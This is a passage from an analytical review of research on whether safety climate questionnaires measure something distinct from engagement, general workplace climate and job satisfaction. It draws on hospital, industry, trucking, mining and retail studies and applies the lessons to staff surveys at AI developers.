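Daugherty Biddison and colleagues suggest that hospitals might streamline their quality improvement efforts. If that means running one survey instead of two, hospitals would lose information. Even with a correlation of 0.69, the two scores share less than half of their variation. Some of the rest is noise, but some comes from units that score differently on engagement and safety climate. Team A, the tired team that had twice held back a model, would be one of these more interesting units.

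Two other studies looked at whether engagement comes before safety culture. *Workplace engagement and workers' compensation claims as predictors for patient safety culture* (2012) followed teams at a large American medical centre from 2007 to 2009. Teams with higher engagement in 2007, and those whose engagement rose more afterwards, had stronger patient safety cultures in 2009. These were the two strongest predictors. Teams with fewer claims for workplace injuries also scored higher on safety culture, independently of engagement. The claims data are useful because they don't come from a questionnaire. The rise in engagement is weaker evidence that engagement comes first, because it runs up to the year of the safety survey, and a good mood in a team in 2009 would have raised both scores.

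*Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate* (Brubakk, Svendsen and colleagues, 2021) had a larger sample and a clearer order of events. Staff in 970 clinical units in south-eastern Norway answered a general survey of their work environment in 2011, then the seven safety climate statements of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire in 2012 and 2014. The three rounds produced 91,225 completed surveys. Brubakk and colleagues dropped the general survey's questions on patient safety and tested whether the other 17 factors predicted changes in a unit's safety climate between 2012 and 2014.

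Tested one at a time, 14 of the 17 factors predicted change in safety climate. A unit that scored 10 points higher on engagement in 2011, on a scale of 0 to 100, gained about one point more in safety climate. The three engagement questions ask whether people look forward to work, whether they want to change employer and how satisfied they are, so they are closer to job satisfaction. When the factors were combined in a single model, only "Improvement", "Quality" and "Patient-Centered" remained as predictors, and engagement did not.

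"Improvement" was the only one of these factors that also predicted every other outcome in the study. It is also the least surprising predictor, because its content partly overlaps with the safety climate scale. Three of its four statements are about reporting adverse events, feeling safe to report them and discussing them openly. The safety climate scale includes questions about whether it is difficult to discuss errors and whether colleagues encourage staff to report concerns. Brubakk and colleagues acknowledge that "Improvement" could be seen as a reflection of safety climate, though they cite research that treats the two as separate. They also credit the three factors with explaining nearly 30% of the variation, but the model included each unit's size and its 2012 score. Units that start low have more room to rise, so the starting score explains some of that 30%.

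The "commitment" factor in the Norwegian survey, which covers praising the organization to friends, feeling inspired by it and being proud of it, resembles belief in the company. It predicted which units kept a good safety climate. Brubakk and colleagues call a unit's climate mature when more than 60% of its staff score at least 75 out of 100. Of the 530 units that were mature in 2012, 401 still were in 2014, and each extra point on commitment in 2011 raised the odds of staying mature by 3.7%. Brubakk and colleagues suggest that committed staff make an extra effort to keep the place safe. Pride could also raise people's answers to the safety questions. In that case, we might expect commitment to have helped less mature units reach the cut-off too, but it had no independent effect among the 440 units that started below it. This slightly favours the extra-effort explanation, but the 60% cut-off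 is too coarse to settle the question.

### Incident reports from a Japanese hospital

Apart from the injury claims, these studies compare staff opinions only with other staff opinions. In *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026) compared staff opinions with the incident files of an 832-bed university hospital near Osaka. They surveyed every employee in April 2021, and 2,734 of 3,316 replied. They excluded incomplete forms and careless answers (one question told respondents which box to tick), leaving 1,500 people for the main analysis.

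The survey measured patient safety culture with a 42-item questionnaire divided into 12 subscales, and work engagement with a nine-item scale. It also measured *psychological safety*, the shared belief that a team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Hata and colleagues counted 6,685 reports of incidents that affected patients between 2018 and 2020, and divided each department's total by its number of staff to get an incident rate. They estimated how each score related to this rate across 98 departments, holding the other scores constant. The figures in the table are standardized, so they can be compared.

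| Score | Association with incidents per employee |
|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.67 |
| Staffing (safety culture) | −0.20 |
| Work engagement | −0.01, not significant |
| Feedback and communication about error (safety culture) | 0.32 |
| Teamwork within units (safety culture) | 0.33 |
| Handoffs and transitions (safety culture) | 0.46 |
| Supervisors' expectations and actions on safety (safety culture) | 0.59 |

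The other seven safety culture subscales had no significant association. Engagement added no information about incidents once the other scores were known, while some of the safety scores added a good deal. This contrast, which was missing from the nurses' survey, is a reason to think that the two kinds of questionnaire measure different things.

Higher scores on four of the five significant safety culture subscales were associated with more reported incidents, including the subscale on whether supervisors promote safety. Hata and colleagues think departments with those scores report incidents more actively, which is plausible, since the incidents come from forms that staff file. The incidents may also have led to the higher scores. The reports date from before the 2021 survey, and departments with many incidents may have received more attention from their managers, which staff then recorded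 in the survey. Either way, a manager who took a high safety culture score to mean fewer reported incidents would often have been wrong.

The −0.67 for psychological safety compares departments with the same safety culture scores. In the same model, departments with higher psychological safety also score higher on all 12 subscales, and higher scores on several of those go with more incidents. For example, psychological safety is related to supervisors' expectations at 0.79, and supervisors' expectations are related to incidents at 0.59, so this indirect route adds 0.79 × 0.59, or about +0.47. All the indirect routes together add about +0.66, which almost exactly cancels the direct −0.67. On the published coefficients, departments where staff felt safer to speak up had fewer incidents than departments with similar safety culture scores, but not fewer overall. This is a much narrower finding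 than the paper's conclusion that raising psychological safety is an effective way to reduce adverse events. With 14 closely related scores and 98 departments, the result could also look different in another hospital.

Hata and colleagues list further limits. Staff underreport incidents and sometimes file the same one twice. The model fitted poorly at department level. They did not formally test whether psychological safety is distinct from safety culture, although psychological safety correlates at 0.82 with the subscale on open communication. They also had no data on how ill each department's patients were.

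The same survey contains a second sign that engagement and safety culture are separate. Staff in their first two years scored highest on most safety culture subscales, and these scores tended to fall with longer service. Engagement dropped sharply after three years and then rose again. It was also higher among people over 40, while most other scores fell with age. If one general feeling about the hospital drove all the answers, the scores should have moved together over a career.

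Engagement in this narrow sense leaves out how people feel about their employer. Hata and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals with major infection-control failures had lower employee engagement than other hospitals, and they suggest its result differs from theirs because it defined engagement differently. That study counted the relationship with the organization, whereas the scale used in Osaka covers only the work itself. Pride in a company and absorption in its work may therefore relate to safety differently. This matters for a developer whose staff might love the research but distrust the management, or the reverse.

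### Who rates the care

The Japanese result on engagement is part of a wider pattern in which links between staff wellbeing and good care depend on who judges the care. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* (van de Voort, Leistikow and Weenink, 2025) is an umbrella review of 55 reviews, four of which dealt with work engagement.

Both reviews that examined staff ratings of care quality found that engaged staff gave better ratings. A meta-analysis by Wee and Lai (2022) found no relation between engagement and patients' ratings. It also found that engagement went with lower quality when researchers measured quality objectively, but van de Voort and colleagues note that it doesn't explain what the objective measure was. The findings on patient ratings and objective quality come from this one meta-analysis, so they support only a cautious conclusion.

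These results fit a halo effect. A nurse who is absorbed in her job sees her ward's care as good, and her opinion of her own work affects both scores. A patient rates the care without knowing how the nurse feels. If engagement improved care in ways that patients could notice, some of the relation should have remained when patients rated the care instead of nurses.

Similarly, two of the burnout reviews covered by the umbrella review linked burnout in doctors to more errors that the doctors perceived themselves, but not to more errors found by auditing patients' charts. Exhausted doctors may judge themselves more harshly, or notice mistakes that are never recorded in a chart.

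Staff ratings still deserve some weight, because staff can see things that patients cannot. Patients know whether a nurse was kind and whether the call bell worked, but seldom whether someone checked a dose twice. A difference between staff and patient ratings therefore doesn't prove that the staff are wrong. Engagement is also linked to some more objective outcomes. Wee and Lai found lower seven-day mortality among patients of engaged nurses, though not of engaged doctors. van de Voort and colleagues report that *The Association Between Health Care Staff Engagement and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2021), a meta-analysis, linked engagement to fewer errors and adverse events. In another review, on doctors, two studies linked engagement to fewer errors and two found no association. van de Voort and colleagues conclude that engagement benefits care overall, but their evidence supports this most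 clearly where staff reported both their engagement and the quality of care.

### How much the two scores overlap

When measured with separate questionnaires, engagement and safety scores in these hospitals correlate at 0.43 to 0.69, so they share roughly a fifth to a half of their variation. A manager therefore can't treat a safety score as independent of morale, but the overlap is too small to call the two a single construct, at least before any correction for passing moods. Engagement better predicted who wanted to leave. In Osaka, it added nothing to the prediction of reported incidents, while some of the safety scores did. The incident finding comes from only one hospital, and the safety scores were often related to incidents in an unexpected direction.

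The practical lesson for an AI developer is to ask whether its safety score predicts a safety outcome better than its engagement score does. The outcome could be something like how teams handled a failed evaluation, as judged by outsiders. A survey provider could reassure the company by showing that the two scores correlate at only 0.55 and that engagement is the better predictor of resignations, but neither result would show that the safety score has anything to do with safety.

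Among the nurses, the parts of the safety scale most closely related to engagement were cleanliness and orderliness (0.53) and absence of job hindrances (0.52), while management support was the least related (0.47). The differences are small, but a tidy ward with few obstacles to work is pleasant to work in whether or not it is safe. The link between safety scores and engagement may therefore partly reflect the general quality of the workplace. None of these hospital studies tried to separate that from safety, though researchers in industry have done more to measure the two side by side.

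## General workplace climate and safety climate in industry

Researchers in industry measure general workplace climate with statements such as "There is good communication between groups in this workplace". People who agree with such statements usually give higher safety climate scores too. Either a well-run workplace helps to create a safe one, or the safety questionnaire measures people's general opinion of the workplace again.

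### Zohar's argument about priority

Zohar built the first safety climate questionnaire in 1980. He defined safety climate as a summary of the broad perceptions that employees share about their work environment, and found that the scores were related to safety audit results. The questionnaire's eight subscales covered topics such as training, management attitudes, the level of risk, the pace of work and the status of the safety officer.

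That early definition does not mention priority, but Zohar's later reviews make it central. *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) adopts his 2011 definition of safety climate as the shared perception of how much priority the workplace gives to safety. Zohar also asked that questionnaires keep to that subject.

Safe procedures take time and effort, while pay usually depends on finishing the job. Beus and colleagues argue that workers therefore often skip slow procedures unless the danger is obvious. Workers watch their managers to learn whether this is acceptable. If a foreman praises a crew for finishing early without asking how they did it, workers learn that speed matters more than safety, whatever the official policy is.

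By this argument, a supportive manager is not evidence of a safe workplace. A warehouse manager might be generous with time off and listen to complaints, yet still expect lorries to leave on schedule with their loads unchecked. His staff could truthfully rate him highly for support, fairness and communication, and those ratings would not show that he puts the schedule ahead of safety. A blunt manager who holds lorries back until their loads are checked would score lower on those general questions but higher on whether safety comes before the schedule.

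Zohar's 2011 model lists seven groups of influences on safety climate, including leadership, commitment to the organization, and job stress and burnout. In the model, these influences are separate from safety climate itself, so researchers who want to study how they affect it have to keep them out of the safety score.

### An inventory of both climates

Silva, Lima and Baptista published the Organizational and Safety Climate Inventory in 2004, after testing it in fifteen organizations that ranged from services to industry. Platania, Paolillo and Silva (2021), in *The Italian Validation of OSCI*, describe it as the only instrument they know of that measures general and safety climate from the same theoretical model. (Silva worked on both versions.)

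The model sorts organizations by whether they look inward or outward and whether they prefer flexibility or control. The combinations give four orientations:

- support (inward and flexible)
- innovation (outward and flexible)
- rules (inward and controlling)
- goals (outward and controlling)

The general questionnaire has 30 statements on the four orientations, many of them about how important something is in the company, such as teamwork, productivity or written instructions. The safety questionnaire covers the same orientations in 11 statements about safety and adds scales on safety as a company value, safety practices and personal involvement with safety. In the Portuguese original, the four safety scales had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.83.

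Platania and colleagues gave Italian versions of the general climate and safety climate questionnaires to 745 employees in 29 work groups, and then to 471 others in 13 work groups. In both samples, the best model for each questionnaire had four parts under one broad factor. In the first sample, this model had a CFI (a measure of fit) of 0.94 for general climate and 0.96 for safety climate, compared with 0.82 and 0.79 for a single-factor model. In the second sample, the preferred models had CFIs of 0.92 for general climate and 0.94 for safety climate.

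These results show that each questionnaire has an internal structure, but Platania and colleagues fitted the two separately. Their tests of discriminant validity also compared factors only within each questionnaire, never a general factor with a safety factor. Under the common rule they used, two factors count as distinct if each explains more of the variation in its own statements than the two share with each other. Every pair passed. Support and goals, both in general climate, came closest to failing. They shared 36% of their variation, while support explained 64% of the variation in its own statements and goals explained 74%. No two safety climate factors shared more than 16%.

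The published figures for the first sample allow a rough version of the missing comparison. The overall scores for general and safety climate correlate at 0.62 between work groups, so they share 38% of their variation. The general index explains 74% of the variation in its components and the safety index 63%, both above 38%, so this pair would pass too. The rule is lenient, though, because with those figures two scores could correlate at up to 0.79 and still count as distinct.

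The correlations between the overall scores, and with the engagement and job satisfaction scales that Platania and colleagues added, are more informative.

| Pair of scores | Between individuals | Between work groups |
|---|---|---|
| General climate and safety climate (first sample) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Engagement and safety climate (first sample) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| General climate and safety climate (second sample) | 0.34 | 0.44 |
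| Job satisfaction and safety climate (second sample) | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Platania and colleagues averaged the answers within each work group, which partly cancels out personal mood. Safety climate then became less closely related to engagement and job satisfaction, and more closely related to general climate. This suggests that the overlap with engagement comes mainly from differences between individuals, while the overlap with general climate comes from differences between workplaces. If so, an AI developer could reduce the influence of engagement on safety climate scores by comparing teams instead of individuals, but general climate would still influence them. The evidence is thin because there were only 13 groups. With so few, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.70.

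In their second study, Platania and colleagues report that general climate predicted safety climate between groups, with a standardized coefficient of 0.45 that was significant at the 0.001 level. If general climate was the only predictor, a coefficient based on 13 groups would have to be about 0.80 to reach that level, so the test probably counted employees instead of groups. Some other figures are also inconsistent. The general index should be the average of its four parts, but in the first sample its mean is 5.11 while the parts average 5.30. Given these problems, the coefficient is best treated as a rough estimate.

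The overlap between general and safety climate is also partly built into the questionnaires. Five of the 30 "general" statements are about safety. One, that management tells people to work in accordance with the safety rules, also appears word for word in the safety questionnaire. Another general statement is that people should keep to safe behaviour even when they want to increase production. This is very close to Zohar's idea of priority, but the inventory counts it toward general climate, under goals.

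The rating method also fails to show whether safety takes priority over productivity. A company where both score 7 out of 7 gets the same safety value as one where safety scores 7 and productivity 3, but employees in the first company might still be unable to say which gives way when the two conflict. Since the inventory asks about both, someone could subtract one score from the other, but the overall scores average the general statements and the safety statements separately.

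### Foundation climates

Neal, Griffin and Hart tested the link between the two climates in a single hospital in 2000. According to Platania and colleagues' summary, general climate predicted safety climate, which in turn was linked to safety performance. General climate thus affects behaviour through safety climate. One questionnaire came from education and the other from health care, which made it hard to trace how particular parts of general climate relate to particular parts of safety climate.

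Other researchers found the same pattern with narrower measures. DeJoy and colleagues identified communication and organizational support as strong contributors to safety climate. Wallace, Popp and Mondore (2006) proposed that the general conditions underlying safety climate, which they called "foundation climates", affect accidents through it. They found that both conditions they examined, relations between management and employees and organizational support, were antecedents of safety climate. Accidents are a better outcome here than self-rated behaviour, because a cheerful employee can overrate how carefully she works but has less influence over the number of recorded accidents.

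Platania and colleagues' explanation is that a group that sees its organization as supportive of its general well-being is more likely to believe that the organization cares about its safety. This is plausible, but it fits both readings. A manager who cares about his staff probably does care whether they get hurt, but employees who infer from his kindness that he puts safety first have not seen him do so. Team B's members made the same inference when they assumed that such good people would be careful.

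The mediation pattern, in which general climate works through safety climate, cannot settle the question either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety climate correlates with safe behaviour at 0.50 and with general climate at 0.58. If general climate affects behaviour only through safety climate, it should correlate with behaviour at 0.58 × 0.50, or 0.29, and add nothing to the prediction once safety climate is in the model. We would see about the same results if both questionnaires measured one overall opinion of the workplace, and the general one were simply a less precise measure of whatever part of that opinion correlates with behaviour.

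### The antecedents of safety climate across 136 studies

*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies of factors associated with a good safety climate. After correction for unreliability, general organizational climate correlated at 0.58 with individual employees' safety climate scores, across 22 studies and 32,694 people. In five studies that compared groups, the corrected correlation was 0.59. The true value seems to vary by setting, mostly between 0.41 and 0.76.

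A correlation of 0.58 means that the two climates share about 34% of their variation, so a safety climate score is not just a relabeled general climate score. As usual, it is uncertain which correction to apply. Dividing by the average ratio that Podsakoff and colleagues reported for answers from the same person would lower the correlation to about 0.35, while correcting for passing moods as Le and colleagues did would raise it.

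Relationships at work overlap with safety climate far more than general climate does.

| Measure | Correlation with safety climate |
|---|---|
| Quality of the relationship with one's boss | 0.73 |
| Quality of the relationship with one's team | 0.68 |
| General organizational climate | 0.58 |
| Leadership, all styles together | 0.48 |
| Job resources, such as control over one's work | 0.35 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.23 |
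| Job demands | −0.23 |

He and colleagues estimate that relationships with boss and team together account for 82% of the variation in safety climate. If that were right, safety climate questionnaires would measure little besides how well people get on at work. But the estimate depends heavily on the correlation between the two kinds of relationship, which He and colleagues put at only 0.21, from eight studies. A higher value would not be surprising, because people who get on with their boss often get on with their team, and both measures come from the same respondents. At a correlation of 0.50, the same formula gives 67%, which is still a bigger problem for safety climate surveys than anything in the general climate figures.

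He and colleagues interpret the result differently. In their account, employees work out what their organization values by talking to supervisors and co-workers, so those with good relationships hear more about safety rules and understand them better. But being better informed would not necessarily make them more favourable about safety. For example, someone who trusts her boss may learn from him that the safety budget has gone. If good relationships only kept staff informed, they would sometimes bring bad news, and a correlation as high as 0.73 suggests that they seldom do. One reason could be that good bosses also run safe teams.

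He and colleagues also modelled several influences on safety climate together. General climate still had a direct effect of 0.23 on safety climate, plus an indirect effect of 0.12 through relationships. Leadership had a total effect of 0.31, all of it through relationships. Most of the underlying studies measured all the variables at the same time, so He and colleagues state that their results do not establish causes, although they call the variables antecedents.

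General climate correlated with safety climate at 0.73 in health care and at 0.57 elsewhere. He et al. suggest that interpersonal relationships matter more in hospitals. Another possibility is that hospital questionnaires contain more general content, such as the job satisfaction items in the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. The gap may also be smaller, since the health care figure comes from only nine studies with 2,090 people and has a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.90. If the difference is real, hospital studies overstate how much the two climates overlap in other workplaces, perhaps including AI developers.

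### Contaminated scales

A questionnaire is *contaminated* if it includes content that does not belong to the quality it is supposed to measure, and *deficient* if it leaves out content that does. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), found that contamination inflated the relationship between safety climate and injuries, while deficiency weakened it.

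Contamination can inflate the relationship between safety climate scores and injuries when the contaminating questions measure something that also predicts injuries. Beus and colleagues' main example is job risk. Suppose roofers and office clerks have equally careful managers, and the questionnaire includes "My job is hazardous", scored so that agreement lowers the safety climate score. The roofers will score lower and have more injuries. The questionnaire will seem to predict injuries well, but only because roofing is more dangerous than office work. Zohar's 1980 questionnaire had a subscale on the level of risk, so the problem goes back to the start of the field.

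He and colleagues found that individuals who saw their environment as hazardous gave lower safety climate scores (−0.34), but groups in hazardous environments had higher ones (0.32). The group figure comes from only three studies. They suggest that some safety climate scales may partly measure job risk.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking staff how dangerous advanced AI is. The answers would describe the technology, or employees' beliefs about it, rather than what the company does when a test conflicts with a launch date. People who joined because they worry about AI would answer differently from colleagues who don't, even if they were on the same team and saw the same decisions.

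In their 2010 meta-analysis, Beus and colleagues name job risk, fatalism and personal attitudes to safety as contaminants. They do not list general support or good management, so the meta-analysis does not show how those affect a safety score. Their 2017 work on a cross-industry measure is more useful for that question. They collected 1,504 statements from 62 published safety climate questionnaires. Three of the researchers judged each statement against Zohar's definition, and they discarded 570 (38%).

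Some of the discarded statements were about the respondent ("I regularly contribute to our safety efforts"), some were about personal beliefs, and some were about the hazards of the job. Others had no direct connection with safety, such as "My supervisor checks on my work very carefully". Beus and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group, so the 38% is not an estimate of how much general management content the field's questionnaires contain. It does show that researchers can't assume that all the items in a published safety climate scale are about safety climate. The judges also designed the new measure, and other experts might have discarded different statements.

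After removing duplicates, badly written statements and those too specific to one industry, Beus and colleagues had 133 left, which they sorted into seven themes:

- leaders' commitment to safety
- safety communication
- safety training
- coworkers' safety practices
- safety equipment and housekeeping
- involvement in safety
- rewards for safety

They shortened the list and tested it in five samples. One broad factor explained the seven themes, both for individuals and for work groups. Work groups' scores were related to safety incidents that the organizations had recorded before and after the survey. A broad factor is better evidence for safety climate when general statements have been removed from the questionnaire, but it could still reflect a halo effect.

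Based on this research, *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research* (Bergman and Payne, 2018) recommends keeping measures free of contamination and deficiency and assessing safety climate more than once a year.

### Statements about a particular kind of work

Asking about concrete situations also makes a questionnaire less dependent on general opinion. A statement usable in any workplace is that the supervisor frequently talks about safety. One specific to truck drivers is that the boss lets them change their schedule when they are getting too tired. The truck drivers' statement describes something that either happens or doesn't, and it sets safety against delivery times, as Zohar's argument requires.

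He and colleagues summarize three comparisons of the two types:

- Huang and colleagues (2012) found that a questionnaire written for trucking had effects about twice as large as a universal one, for both safe driving and later injuries.
- Keiser and Payne (2018) compared five industry-specific questionnaires with universal ones. In workplaces where safety is less prominent, the specific questionnaire was more strongly related to all six safety outcomes they examined.
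- Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in a meta-analysis, found that specific questionnaires were more strongly related to behaviour that staff reported themselves, but that universal ones were more strongly related to objective outcomes such as injuries.

Keiser and Payne's finding seems the most relevant to AI developers. Nothing in an office looks dangerous, and "safety" could mean fire exits, harassment, data protection or the behaviour of a model. With a universal survey statement, each employee has to decide what "safety" means, and someone with no particular meaning in mind may answer based on how much she trusts the company. A statement about delaying a launch after an unclear test result is less open to interpretation.

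Jiang and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, however. When the same person reports how her boss handles protective gloves and how often she wears hers, the two answers may agree because the questions are so similar. The specific questionnaires did worse when tested against injury records, which don't have this problem.

Data from He and colleagues also cast doubt on whether specific wording keeps general opinion of the workplace out of safety climate scores. General climate correlated with safety climate at 0.57 when the safety questionnaire was industry-specific and at 0.59 when it was universal, a difference that was not significant. Relationships with boss and team correlated more strongly with scores on the specific questionnaires (0.79) than on the universal ones (0.63), perhaps partly because many of the specific statements are about what the boss does. Concrete statements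 are probably worth using because people understand them better, but on this evidence they do not make the answers less dependent on how people get on with their boss.

### Cause or contents

The size of the overlap can't show whether general climate produces safety climate or whether safety climate questionnaires largely measure general climate, but some other results offer evidence.

If safety climate scores mostly reflected admiration for a company and its leaders, they should correlate more strongly with transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire staff with a vision, than with transactional leadership, in which they reward good work and correct mistakes. He et al. found the reverse. Safety climate correlated at 0.67 with transactional leadership and 0.44 with transformational leadership, and the margins of error don't overlap. This fits Zohar's argument that employees learn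 priorities from what managers reward and punish. The transactional figure comes from only six studies, but it is encouraging for anyone who worries that a charismatic founder could raise a safety score through charm alone.

A more direct test is to change one word in each statement. Sawhney, Sinclair and colleagues (2018), in *One Climate or Many*, wrote 13 statements about safety climate and made two copies, replacing "safety" with "health" in one and "stress" in the other. If people answered from a general opinion of their employer, all the statements should form one factor. They tested the scales on students, online workers and firefighters and concluded that the three climates are distinct, so respondents do pay attention to what the question is about. Distinct factors can still be closely related, though. In an earlier study that the paper cites, adding health climate to safety climate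 explained only another 1.8% of the variation in health outcomes. Nobody in these studies seems to have tried "speed" or "cost" as the replacement word, which would test Zohar's idea of priority much more directly.

In principle, the strongest evidence comes from the order in which surveys and injuries occur. In their 2010 meta-analysis, Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate more strongly than safety climate predicted future injuries. Employees apparently revise their opinion of how seriously their workplace takes safety when someone gets hurt, so the score responds to safety events. That is hard to explain if the questionnaire only measures whether people like working there, though a bad accident could also turn staff against their employer in general, and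 the meta-analysis did not track general climate.

To tell whether a safety questionnaire is measuring the general climate or the general climate is a cause of the safety climate, researchers would have to measure both climates before and after something that affects only one of them. Training supervisors to talk about safety should raise the safety score and leave ratings of communication and fairness roughly unchanged. A better canteen and a fairer holiday rota should do the opposite. If the safety score rises just as much after the new canteen as after the training, the questionnaire is measuring the general climate. If the general climate is a cause, the safety score should rise later and by less, and only where managers also changed how they handle conflicts between safety and the schedule. He and colleagues suggest studying mergers, where two established climates have to become one.

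## Truck drivers and miners: when safety itself improves job satisfaction

When a quarry cuts corners on safety, the workers who get hurt are the same people who fill in its staff survey. Miners, truck drivers and shop workers therefore have reason to like their jobs more when their employer protects them. If they do, safety and job satisfaction scores will rise and fall together even if both questionnaires are sound.

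### Protection as a favour to return

Social exchange theory, which the sociologist Peter Blau set out in 1964, starts from the idea that people feel obliged to return a benefit, even though the two sides haven't agreed on what is owed or when. Trust grows as both sides keep returning favours and the favours get bigger.

Suppose a quarry replaces a worn guard on a conveyor belt before anyone gets hurt or an inspector complains. The workers conclude that the managers care about them. They trust the company more, like the job better and are less inclined to leave, and they may also follow the safety rules in return. Any of these steps can fail. Workers may not notice the new guard, or may think the company only wanted to avoid a fine.

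The theory of work adjustment leads to the same prediction without relying on a sense of obligation. It holds that people are satisfied when a job meets their needs, including safety. Morrow and Crum used this theory in a 1998 study. In *The role of organizational trust in safety climate's influence on organizational outcomes* (2010), Kath, Magley and Marmet believe that study was the first to find a direct link between safety climate and job satisfaction.

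Under either theory, safety climate and job satisfaction would correlate even with perfect measures of both. A correlation of zero would be worrying, since it would suggest that workers did not notice or did not care whether the company protected them.

### Drivers and miners

Trucking companies are short of drivers, and the usual incentives no longer set one employer apart from another. In *Leavin' on My Mind*, Swartz, Douglas and colleagues (2017) examined whether safety might do so. Among 553 truck drivers, those who saw a better safety climate had much more favourable attitudes to the job overall, and drivers with favourable attitudes were much less inclined to leave. In a study of truck drivers based on social exchange theory, Huang and colleagues (2016) found that job satisfaction *mediated* the link between safety climate and wanting to leave, which is consistent with safety climate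 affecting satisfaction and satisfaction affecting the wish to leave. This held for drivers' views of safety climate both in the whole company and in their own group.

Balogun, Andel and Smith (2020), in *"Digging Deeper" into the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Turnover Intention*, tested the same chain on American workers who mine stone, sand and gravel. They surveyed 459 people at an annual safety refresher course and analysed 452 of the forms. Six statements covered safety climate, two job satisfaction and one thoughts of quitting.

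Among the miners Balogun and colleagues studied, safety climate correlated with job satisfaction at 0.478. Correcting for unreliability raises this to about 0.56, so the two scores share roughly 31% of their variation. Thoughts of quitting correlated with safety climate at −0.326 and with job satisfaction at −0.515. When Balogun and colleagues held satisfaction constant, the link between safety climate and thoughts of quitting shrank to −0.109, about a third of its original size. The nurses in Guangdong showed much the same pattern, with engagement in place of satisfaction.

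The safety questionnaire was better than most in one respect, because it included a statement close to Zohar's idea of priority: that the workplace takes no significant shortcuts when workers' health and safety are at stake. The scores also do not seem to just reflect how dangerous each job is. Office staff averaged 4.12 out of 5, and equipment operators, who face far more of the hazards, averaged 3.99, a difference small enough to be chance.

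Balogun and colleagues conclude that mine operators who improve safety climate will have more satisfied staff and lower turnover. Their data do not establish this, as they partly acknowledge. The respondents came from several companies and each answered once, so the study cannot show whether miners rated safety highly because their quarry was well run or because they were generally cheerful. They also answered during a safety course, when safety was presumably on their minds.

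### Trust in a chain of grocery stores

Kath and colleagues treated trust as the link between safety and job satisfaction. They surveyed staff of a large grocery chain in New England and kept responses from 599 people in 97 workgroups, each a single department in one store. Three statements were about whether the department manager gives safety a high priority, and three were about whether the manager welcomes safety concerns. The researchers averaged these answers within each workgroup. The trust statements were about the company, for instance that it has high integrity.

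Each figure in the table is the difference in an employee's answer that goes with a one-point difference in the workgroup's safety score.

| Outcome | Manager's priority for safety | Same, with trust held constant | Manager's openness to safety concerns | Same, with trust held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.540 | 0.242 | 0.425 | 0.197 |
| Intention to leave | −0.456 | −0.116 (not significant) | −0.369 | −0.115 (not significant) |
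| Motivation to work safely | 0.461 | 0.351 | 0.315 | 0.216 |

Holding trust constant removes more than half of the link with job satisfaction and around 70% of the link with wanting to leave, but only 24% to 31% of the link with motivation to work safely. If the safety questions measured only a general opinion of the company, all three links should have shrunk by about the same proportion. Similar wording may explain part of the difference, though, since the motivation questions are also about safety.

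The raw correlations are less encouraging. As in the Swiss hospital survey, the safety scales were related almost as closely to job satisfaction as to another safety measure. The manager's priority for safety correlated at 0.54 with motivation to work safely and at 0.49 with job satisfaction. For openness to concerns, the figures were 0.46 and 0.45.

Trust may also add little as a separate link between safety and job satisfaction. Trust and job satisfaction correlated at 0.70, or about 0.87 after correction for unreliability, so the employees who thought the grocer had good intentions were nearly the same people as those who liked working there. Trust was therefore close to a second measure of satisfaction, and the finding that it "explains" most of the link between safety and satisfaction is weak evidence for why the two are linked.

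Kath and colleagues also report that the link between safety climate and trust is stronger in departments where the pace of work conflicts with safety. That would be valuable evidence, because employees should have more trust in an employer that protects them even when doing so slows the work. But the scale used to measure this conflict may be scored in reverse. Its statements are about job duties that prevent people from working safely, and employees averaged 3.81 out of 5 on it. People with higher scores also trusted the company more (0.27), gave their manager better safety ratings (0.24) and were less inclined to leave (−0.21). These results would be strange if a high score meant that the job kept them from working safely. If the researchers reversed the scoring so that a high score meant little conflict, the finding would be the opposite of their conclusion.

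The study's only outcome from outside the questionnaire was the injuries the company recorded in the 20 months after the survey. Departments whose staff were more motivated to work safely did not have fewer injuries. This is a weak test because injuries were rare and nearly everyone claimed to be highly motivated. Some employees may have exaggerated their motivation, since they logged in with an identifier that linked their answers to their personnel and accident records. Only 47% of those invited took part, and Kath and colleagues note that people with little trust in the company may have stayed away.

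### What a survey on one day cannot show

All the surveys of drivers, miners and grocery staff described here are *cross-sectional*, meaning they measured everyone's opinions once, so they cannot show whether safety climate or job satisfaction came first. Satisfaction could plausibly have come first, since Zohar's 2011 model lists commitment to the organization among the causes of safety climate.

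Holding trust constant does not help, for the same reason that mediation could not settle the question about general climate. The link between safety climate and satisfaction would shrink in the same way if trust came first and raised both scores.

Social exchange theory predicts that grateful employees will repay their employer with extra effort, such as helping colleagues with tasks outside their job. A plain halo effect does not obviously predict this. *Beyond Safety* (2013), a conference poster, tested the prediction on 360 American nurses. Nurses who saw a better safety climate were more satisfied and less inclined to leave, and their scores for harmful behaviour at work also correlated with safety climate. But safety climate did not correlate with voluntary helpfulness, the most natural way to return a favour. The evidence is weak because it comes from a short abstract, but it counts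 against the full exchange account. It does not count against the simpler explanation that people like safe jobs.

Workers can also be satisfied with their jobs without trusting their employer. *Organizational trust in the workplace*, a 2026 study of workers in Ecuador, points out that satisfaction may reflect good pay or convenient hours, and that staff can rate the climate well while doubting senior management.

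An experiment would be better evidence. In 2002 Zohar changed how supervisors monitored and rewarded safe work. Workers used earplugs more and had fewer minor injuries, and the improvement was still there five months later. A similar experiment that also measured job satisfaction would test the first half of the exchange account directly.

### A survey without safety questions that predicts accidents

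Many studies have found the opposite, that engaged workers have fewer accidents. In a meta-analysis of 203 samples, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) found that engaged workers tended to work more safely and burned-out workers less safely. Of the job features that help employees, a supportive environment most consistently explained engagement, burnout and safety outcomes across industries.

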